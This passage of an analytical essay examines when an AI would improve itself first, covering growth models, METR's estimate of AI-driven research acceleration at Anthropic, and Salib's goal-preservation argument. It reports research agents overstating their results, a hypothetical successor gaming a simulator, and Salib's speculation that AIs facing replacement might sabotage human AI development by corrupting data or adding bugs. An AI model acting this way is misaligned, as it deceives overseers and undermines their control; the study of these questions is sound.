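Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3, and if the values are swapped, r is 0.7. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but in the first case the supply of researchers more than makes up for it.

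Other papers define r as the ratio λ/β. Both definitions give r = 1 when λ equals β, so they share the same threshold for faster-than-exponential growth, but otherwise their values differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.75. Two papers' estimates of r may therefore differ only because the papers define r differently.

The equation also helps with a dispute between Thorstad and Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a case in which the effort going into AI design rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, while further improvement becomes easier in the same proportion. In the equation, this means r = 2. Bostrom bases the case on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because sustaining the doublings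 took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

He is right about this, but an eighteenfold rise is small compared with the growth in transistor counts, which doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014 and so multiplied by about three million. If there was no duplicated effort (λ = 1), β is only about 0.19, because 3,000,000^0.19 is roughly 18, and r is about 1.8. With λ = 0.5, β is about 0.10 and r is 1.4. So if chips had designed their own successors, without being limited by factories or money, falling research productivity alone would not have prevented explosive growth. Those are large assumptions, and the calculation concerns the quantity of computing, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's point that intelligence lags far behind computing power.

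### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. An actual AI has to finish a round of improvement before benefiting from it. Forethought's paper, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that this delay makes unlimited growth in a finite time much harder to achieve.

If every round takes at least a day, at most about 300 rounds fit into the catalyst AI's ten months. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the AI's ability after ten months is also finite. The same reasoning works for any minimum round length and any date. Growth might still be far faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity.

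To reach infinite ability in a finite time, the AI has to complete infinitely many rounds before some fixed date, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to be finite. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on add up to 4 years. Rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit, so the AI never finishes them all. Ord proves that ability goes to infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

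Neither condition can compensate for the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, ability stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by a huge factor. If the nth round instead takes a slightly shorter 1/n^1.01 years, ability becomes infinite within a finite time, even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

Growth without limit can still be too slow to be useful to an AI in a hurry. Suppose an AI's ability rises by 10% in the first round, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on, with each gain equal to 10% divided by the round number. Its ability would never level off, as it would if the gains halved every round, but it would take more than 600 rounds to double.

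Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI may redesign its scaffold in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. If generation time falls to some minimum and each round still improves ability by the same percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then becomes a very fast exponential, until ability approaches a ceiling.

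### Why a few measurements can't settle it

Forethought gives an example of growth that is faster than exponential but never makes ability infinite. Suppose an AI's monthly gains are 10%, 20% and 30%. If the pattern continued for ten months, ability would be 67 times its starting level, and it would go on rising faster and faster, but it would not become infinite on any particular date. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential does reach infinity by a particular date, so accelerating gains alone don't show that ability is heading there.

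Explosive growth depends on how returns behave at every level of ability, including levels no system has reached. Growth that is slow in one range can speed up in another, and fast growth can slow down. The returns we measure today are therefore only limited evidence about what comes next, unless we already know the form of the equation.

This limitation applies to both sides of the dispute over the proportionality thesis. Thorstad criticizes Chalmers for generalizing from one moment in the history of computing. Decades of diminishing returns to human research are a much larger sample, but they also come from one part of the curve.

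Noise also makes it harder to tell whether r is above or below 1 when it is close to 1. After a tenfold rise in ability, the percentage growth rate has fallen by 11% if r is 0.95 and risen by 12% if r is 1.05. These two values of r lead to very different long-run outcomes, but a measurement with an error of 15% is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

The priority claim is easier to check, because an AI with a deadline doesn't need to know when the gains will end. If the catalyst AI has run two rounds that added 10% and 9%, it can decide whether to run a third mostly from those gains and the time left. For an AI with a horizon of decades, uncertainty about distant returns makes it hard to predict when it would stop.

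### Choosing a scale for intelligence

Even a perfect record of past gains can look like different kinds of growth, depending on the scale. Progress in computer chess has been roughly linear in Elo, the rating system for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Forethought doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure.

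Whether ability goes to infinity by some date depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity grows without limit by then, so does its logarithm, so switching between odds and Elo makes no difference. But the choice still matters when only one of the scales has a maximum. Suppose an AI completes 90% of its tasks, then 99%, then 99.9%. Its success rate can't exceed 100%, but the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite once the AI stops making mistakes on that kind of task. An infinite METR time horizon would mean much the same, and an AI that achieved it might still be slow to learn or lack creativity.

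For the priority claim, gains should be measured by progress towards the goal. A checker can count how many old catalyst problems each version solves per week, and work out k and r from how that count changes between versions. If ability has doubled on some benchmark but the weekly count has risen by 5%, the AI should use the 5% in its planning.

The scale also determines what kind of explosion a model describes. In the derivation of r = 1 + λ − β, A stood for efficiency. If A rises a hundredfold, the developer can run a hundred times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each is no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also put some effort into becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do better with a mixture of the two.

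More labor might not produce more intelligence, though. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that current methods might fail on problems whose answers are hard to score, even with unlimited compute. A hundred copies of the catalyst AI could test a hundred times as many ideas in simulation and still miss one that only a better chemist would think of. Evidence for an efficiency explosion therefore supports the priority claim only if the AI uses the extra labor to build a more intelligent successor.

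### How long improvement stays first

The growth equation can be combined with the kT rule, which the AI can apply again at any point with its current rate of improvement and the months left. If output is proportional to ability and the curve doesn't reach infinity before the deadline, the best time to spend on improvement is

(kT − 1) / (k(2 − r)) months

The table uses k = 0.2 and a horizon of ten months. An AI that never improved would produce 10 units.

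| r | Type of growth | Months improving first | Output | Months to reach 100 times the ability, if it never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 1.7 | 10.8 | 25,000 |
| 0 | Linear | 2.5 | 11.3 | 495 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 3.3 | 11.9 | 90 |
| 1 | Exponential | 5.0 | 13.6 | 23 |
| 1.2 | Faster than exponential | 6.3 | 15.8 | 15 |

People who argue about an intelligence explosion are disagreeing about the last column, which ranges from about two thousand years to fifteen months. The time spent on self-improvement varies far less. Even an AI with steeply diminishing returns should spend over a month and a half improving itself before it starts the job.

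If "first" means the largest share of effort, r matters more. In this example, the AI spends more than half of its time on improving itself only if growth is faster than exponential. At r = 1.5, the formula implies that the AI keeps improving itself until the deadline, when its ability would become infinite. A minimum generation time rules out this kind of result, so the formula needs one in such cases.

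Whether gains continue also affects how self-improvement compares with other investments. Suppose a round spent acquiring compute takes as long as a round of self-improvement and always adds 9.5% to output. If self-improvement adds 10% every round, it stays slightly ahead. If its gains halve each round, it is ahead only in the first, and any further preparation after that should go into compute.

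None of this matters if the AI's only method is an eight-month training run, because it could finish just one before its deadline.

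## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The kT rule needs a value for k, which the examples so far have assumed. In principle, researchers could measure k directly by giving an AI a month, a fixed amount of compute and no human help, and telling it to improve itself or build a successor. They would then compare the original AI with its successor on the old catalyst problems. If the successor solves 8% more in the same time, k is 0.08.

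The main studies from 2026 measure only related quantities: how fast a whole company's models improve, how much more its staff get done, or how well an AI carries out a single research project. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that research agents already make products such as training code more efficient, but the process that creates those products usually stays the same. Agents that work on their own research process have shown promise in coding, but their effect on the efficiency of frontier AI research is still unclear.

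### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

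The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

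The confidence interval understates how much the estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added recent unreleased models. He argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen one jump and otherwise steady progress.

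METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would still be about 1.2. If the pace has actually risen only to 1.4, AI accounts for 0.32 of the extra 0.4.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. Such factors are hard to separate. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In the same few months, developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models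 had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on. Scores on an index can therefore rise faster partly because developers are training harder on the kinds of task it contains.

Measurement is also becoming harder as models approach the top scores on existing benchmarks, which METR says Anthropic's models are increasingly doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported that progress is becoming harder to measure in METR's update on public models two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

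METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. According to Globaia's summary, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and may have missed some. Outsiders can't check this part because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

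So the public can examine one benchmark trend but has to take a larger judgment on trust. METR gave readers some help in assessing that judgment by listing what it had seen but couldn't describe, and by disclosing that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of research, so small differences near a factor of 2 matter in practice. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish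 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a faster company to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company whose models improve twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

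Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress must become more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. For example, if algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast as before. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

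Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally and only labor increases, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labor, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labor.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need an ever larger boost to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the boost needed today is about tenfold. She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

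That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the results provided little information about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. The same objections may apply to informal reports.

Counts of code don't settle how much AI speeds up research either. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that two different situations could produce this figure. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending the time they save on other bottlenecks. Or it may have sped up coding much less, but extra code was valuable enough that researchers chose to write a lot more of it. Kwa argues that under standard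 economic assumptions, AI plausibly more than doubles each researcher's overall productivity in either case.

The answer also depends on how much of the researchers' work was coding to begin with. In the simplest version of such a model, researchers keep dividing their time as before, and eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5) if coding was half of their work, or 1.7 times (8^0.25) if it was a quarter.

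If Cotra is right, AI has given the company's researchers something like ten times the labor, and its models are improving about twice as fast. That is a large speedup, but much smaller than the increase in labor. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. But it might not compound, because each further doubling of the pace would require an even larger increase in labor unless experiments took fewer resources or researchers could run more of them.

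### When AI does the research alone

Anthropic's researchers choose what their AI systems work on and discard the results that don't help. An AI improving itself on its own initiative would have to make these choices. Two studies from 2026 tested AI on research with much less human guidance, and it did badly in both.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models had not been exposed to the paper describing it and could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better,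 but they had already been exposed to the method.

Neither percentage is a value of k, because a model that reached 15% of the human gain might have improved its successor by a lot or a little, depending on how large the human gain was. Matching a published method is also a demanding test, since researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. Still, an AI that achieves 15% of the human gain but reports more would have trouble managing its own improvement, because it would overestimate k and keep trying to improve itself for too long.

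In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments, and web access. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

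The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of fixing the research. A second test on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

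The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions themselves. Still, the engineering result fits METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers also told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

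The agents used less than half of their money and finished with hours to spare, although they could monitor their spending, were encouraged to use the rest, and had papers that didn't meet their own standard. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents didn't seem to understand what the limits meant, particularly the time limit. The kT rule assumes that an AI knows how much time it has and what it could do with that time. If the catalyst AI plans as badly as these agents did, its decision whether to improve itself or act first may not reflect k or T.

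### Returns to research

A paper that METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented in July 2026 uses data to examine whether today's speed-up in AI research can sustain itself. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. It estimates that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for this to happen. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, it calculates that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

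If the feedback's strength is proportional to that figure, it is about 60% of the critical level. An improvement worth 1 unit then leads to another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5. Feedback of this strength can make a company's progress much faster as long as its staff and compute keep growing, but the effect fades if they stop growing. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that can't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation tentative and think the feedback has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

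One input to the calculation is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. (This is the ratio λ/β, which some papers call r.) A return of 1 means that efficiency grows as fast as research effort. The paper collects several estimates of how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance.

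To see what they imply, suppose a third of research spending goes on staff, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and two thirds on experiments, whose compute grows 3.3-fold. These values are close to estimates the paper cites, though the compute estimate covers all chips, not only those used in experiments. Research effort then grows about threefold a year, which gives the following returns.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied return to research |
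|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The returns differ fivefold because the estimates of algorithmic progress differ. The data on effort are also poor, because companies don't publish how much compute they use to run AI researchers, and staff totals don't show how many people do research. Outsiders are also unsure how much compute has gone into training models since 2024, which makes recent algorithmic progress hard to measure.

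### The dispute over compute

A return above 1 would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if better algorithms increased every part of research effort by the same proportion. The main objection is that better algorithms increase labor much more than experiments. A more efficient model lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each of them still needs compute to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

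If labor makes up half of research effort and the amount of experimenting stays fixed, the return has to exceed 2, and only the highest estimate in the table does. If labor makes up a third, as in the example, the return has to exceed 3, and none of the estimates is that high.

Both cases assume that labor can partly replace experiments, for instance because better researchers choose better tests. If labor is a poor substitute, there may be a hard limit on how much it can speed up research. Suppose progress is the harmonic mean of labor and experiments, which both start at 1. With experiments fixed, ten times the labor makes research 1.8 times as fast, a hundred times the labor makes it 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labor makes it twice as fast. Under the more generous square-root rule in Cotra's argument, the same increases in labor make research 3.2 and 10 times as fast.

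Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth. Whitfill and a co-author tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but the results were inconclusive. In the table, algorithms seem to have improved faster for frontier models than for small ones, which hints that compute matters a great deal. Some of the apparent gains from better ideas may depend on having more chips. But efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same number of chips.

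METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence for the optimistic view of compute. But Anthropic is still acquiring chips, and an AI with a fixed amount of compute could hit a limit that Anthropic never reaches.

Even a real acceleration might not last or spread. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the development process until another part limits overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, if the basic code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as fast. AI could also become much better at finding efficient algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at other work, such as chemistry.

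### A rough value of k

We can use these figures to estimate k very roughly. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances about 14 points a year on its index, or 1.2 a month. If we measure ability by research productivity, and each point raises that productivity by 9%, ability grows by about 10% a month. We can treat this as the pace before the acceleration and multiply it by METR's estimates for Anthropic.

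That gives the company's k, which includes what its people and new chips contribute, so the AI's own part is smaller. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, at 1.9 times the old pace it contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 10%, or about 7% a month. The table repeats this calculation for METR's lower figure, which includes all developers, and for the top of its confidence interval.

| Pace compared with before | Company's k | Part due to AI | kT over ten months, AI's part only |
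|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

If we use the company's k, kT is above 1 in every row, so an AI with ten months left should start by improving itself, but if we count just the AI's part, it should do so only in the last row. The evidence therefore doesn't settle even the simplest version of the choice, because the result depends on whether we credit the AI with work that people and chips helped it do.

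The part due to AI is probably still too high for an AI working alone, because it includes what AI achieved with researchers directing it and a large company's compute. Suppose the catalyst AI could supply a hundredth of Anthropic's AI labor and run a hundredth of its experiments. It would improve a hundredth as fast under Cotra's square-root rule, with a k of about 0.0007. Improving itself first would then be worthwhile only if its horizon were at least about 115 years.

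That number shouldn't be taken literally either. The catalyst AI might find a quick change to its scaffold that helps with chemistry and uses almost no resources, and an index of a company's best models doesn't measure such gains. Measuring them would require testing this particular AI with the access it really has.

Even if we measured k, we would learn only whether improving first was a good plan. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, people in AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so Anthropic's faster progress doesn't show what its models would choose.

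## Checking that the improved system keeps the goal

Suppose the catalyst AI spends two months training a successor that is three times as good at chemistry. But the successor pursues high scores in the company's simulator, whether or not its compounds would work in a factory. It spends the remaining eight months exploiting flaws in the simulator, and the company gets no catalyst. The original AI would have done better to spend all ten months looking for the catalyst itself.

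An AI that cares about its goal therefore has a reason to avoid any successor that would pursue something else. Omohundro included goal preservation in his list of AI drives, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions still work towards it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists self-improvement and goal preservation next to each other among its drives. But the two can conflict, since a change that makes an AI more intelligent may also change what it pursues.

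Chalmers accepted that some AIs might be disinclined to create successors. Salib goes further and argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

### How much risk to accept

Whether an AI should take the risk depends on how much it stands to gain. Count the original AI's total output as 1. Let m be the factor by which an upgrade multiplies that total, after allowing for the delay, and let p be the chance that the successor has a different goal. If a successor with a different goal is worth nothing to the original, the AI should improve only if

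(1 − p) × m > 1

An upgrade that triples output is worth making only if the probability that the successor abandons the goal is below two thirds. An AI could therefore rationally go ahead even if it thought its successor was more likely than not to abandon the goal.

A successor with other goals might also do damage. For instance, it could ruin catalysts that the company already has. If it destroys h times what the original would have produced, the condition becomes

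p < (m − 1) / (m + h)

When m and h are both 3, the limit falls to one third. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of losing the goal for upgrades of different sizes.

| Total output multiplied by | Limit if a successor with other goals is worth nothing | Limit if it also destroys three times the original's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 2% |
| 1.4 | 29% | 9% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 69% |

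The second row shows the earlier upgrade, which takes three of the catalyst AI's ten months and doubles its monthly output. The upgrade raises total output from 10 units to 14, so the AI should refuse it if the chance of losing the goal is above 29%, even if a bad successor would do no harm.

An AI that only has to reach a target should accept less risk that its successor will lose the goal. Suppose the company will accept any catalyst that costs 10% less, and the AI already has a 90% chance of finding one. A perfect successor can raise that chance only to 100%, so the AI should accept at most a 10% risk.

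Risk also builds up over several rounds. In an earlier example, each round took half a month and added 10% to output, and the best plan was nine rounds. If each round also carries a 1% chance of losing the goal for good, the AI should stop after eight, and its expected output falls from 13.0 units to 11.9. At 5%, it shouldn't run any rounds. The first round breaks even at a risk of about 4%.

An intelligence explosion would need many more rounds than that. Chalmers's example of 10% gains per generation takes 49 generations to reach a hundredfold increase. If each generation has a 1% risk of losing the goal, the last system has a 61% chance of still having it, and at a 5% risk the chance is 8%. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar chain, in which each AI system refuses to help build the next unless the next will refuse in the same way. According to the paper, this would probably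 be extremely difficult, because steering one system's behavior reliably is already hard and steering many generations would presumably be harder.

### Why a successor might pursue something else

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its maker wants. Salib starts from the usual reasons for thinking that powerful AI endangers people: alignment is hard, a system of almost any ability can have almost any goal, and resources and survival are useful for very different goals. These reasons also apply when the maker is an AI. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and realizes its mistake when the new system starts taking apart the first AI's hardware.

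An AI seems to have one advantage over a human maker. Its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, is code that it can copy. But if the formula credits each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, a new system trained with a copy of the formula would be a rival. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single score, or by retraining itself so that only one system ever exists.

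Salib argues that even this wouldn't be enough, because an AI may not care about its objective function at all. Training rewards whatever behavior earns a high score, so the AI can come to value something that merely correlated with the score. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which took one key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

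The paperclip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. If it trains a successor on the same score, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that. The successor would score higher, but an AI that values bending would see it as wasting metal.

Salib expects this to be the normal result of training. Many goals correlate with a high score, so a system will probably come across one of those first and then build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People find it easier to plan their day around food than around how many descendants they will have, although evolution selected for descendants. Developers also tend to discard systems that visibly chase the score itself, for example by tampering with it.

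To pass on the goals it has actually learned, the AI would have to find them among billions of weights. Human researchers face the same problem when they try to work out what an AI is pursuing.

Making exact copies avoids retraining, and the copies start with the same learned goals. But if the goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", each copy will try to get the metal for itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely, since training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways none of their members intended.

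He considers faster hardware a safer route, though a limited one. Getting it might require many steps in the physical world, perhaps even building a chip factory, so people would have more chances to notice. Faster hardware still might not be perfectly safe. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would have different opportunities from the original person and would find it hard to deal with a slow world, so its priorities might change.

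Chalmers wouldn't count Salib's safest option as a gain in intelligence. A cautious AI would therefore have an extra reason to get more compute before working on itself, and that reason could be decisive. In the earlier comparison with a = 2, a month spent on intelligence raised output by 10.25%, and a month spent on compute raised it by 9.5%. If the work on intelligence carries a 1% chance of losing the goal, its expected gain drops to 9.1%, which is less than the gain from compute.

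### The order in which three abilities appear

According to Salib, how an AI approaches self-improvement depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI could gain these abilities in six different orders. The last column of the table gives his initial estimate of each order's danger to people, before he considers how likely that order is.

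| Order | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can do both safely | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both safely | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
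| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to become able to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and last to solve alignment, because he thinks each is harder than the one before. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system could have different ones. Salib argues that deliberate self-improvement requires this knowledge too, along with advanced skill in machine learning. Building an aligned successor is harder still, because apparently few of the capable successors an AI could build would be aligned. He points out that most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

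The weakest part of this ranking is the claim that an AI must understand its goals before it can improve itself. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* improves its own scaffold without needing to consider whether a new version might have different goals. Salib sets aside improvement by luck or outside selection because he expects it to be less reliable than directed research, and because he is answering an argument about AIs that rationally pursue goals. That is fair in a reply to that argument, but anyone judging a real AI has to consider these cases.

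An AI may also be able to explain a risk without acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could readily explain why one AI should be wary of a more powerful one. But the models in *AllocBench* did much better on an investment problem when it was presented as a game than when it was part of practical work. An AI might likewise explain Salib's argument correctly and still ignore it when training a successor.

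He adds that if he is wrong about the order and alignment comes before self-improvement, alignment must be easier than he thinks, and people would probably solve it soon too. This is reassuring only if they use the solution before an AI with other goals does.

Salib infers from his preferred order that progress will plateau for a while once AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". An AI at that level would see the danger and decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment.

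An AI might decline to improve itself and still see others go ahead, much as AI companies keep racing while many of their own staff worry about the result. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than companies do. They might show one another their code to prove what they intend, exact copies could predict one another's choices, and there might be very few of them at first. These AIs could also try to stop people from improving AI by corrupting training data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. They would have a motive that people don't, because developers usually stop running old models when better ones arrive.

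Salib published this prediction in May 2024, and AI progress has not plateaued since. At Anthropic, it seems to have sped up. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people decided to build the newer models, and Salib doesn't claim that people will hold back.

It is more telling that AIs have helped build their own replacements. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so it has done a lot of that work. Models like Claude can explain Salib's argument, and if understanding the risk were enough to make an AI resist, we might expect to see some reluctance by now. But this is weak evidence against him, since the models may not pursue long-term goals at all. He also predicted what an AI would do once it could improve itself, and in the 2026 tests the models still couldn't do good AI research on their own.

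Models' own answers to this question are even weaker evidence, because developers train them to give certain answers. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow written rules for their behavior, includes sample answers to a question about self-improving AI. The answer labeled bad calls the idea of enhancing the model's own capabilities compelling, while the good one discusses human values and oversight. A model that has learned to give the good answer might or might not improve itself if it had the chance.

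A checker could get better evidence by giving an AI the same machine learning task twice, once described as work on an ordinary product and once as work on a system with other goals that will replace the AI. If the AI does equally good work both times, it is probably not acting on Salib's argument.

### An economic model of the same problem

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a related conclusion with a model of an economy in which the strong can take whatever the weak own. Gans asks whether a paperclip-making AI that starts with no strength would become strong enough to seize everyone's resources, which would let it make far more paperclips.

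Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with narrower goals, because specialists learn faster. Gans also assumes that gaining power requires an ability to accumulate it, so the paperclip AI would have to switch on a specialist whose goal is power.

That specialist would put all its resources into getting stronger and would soon overtake the paperclip AI. It would take everyone's steel, including the paperclip AI's. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips instead of some, so it leaves the specialist switched off. Gans proves that under these assumptions no AI will activate a power-seeking specialist unless it is one itself.

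But the paperclip AI in this model does switch on research specialists, since they can't take its resources. Similarly, the catalyst AI would build a better chemist but keep control of the laboratory budget. Gans therefore gives a reason to expect AIs to avoid creating more powerful successors, but not more intelligent ones. Salib's summary of the model omits this distinction and describes the AI as improving itself only through specialists in gaining power.

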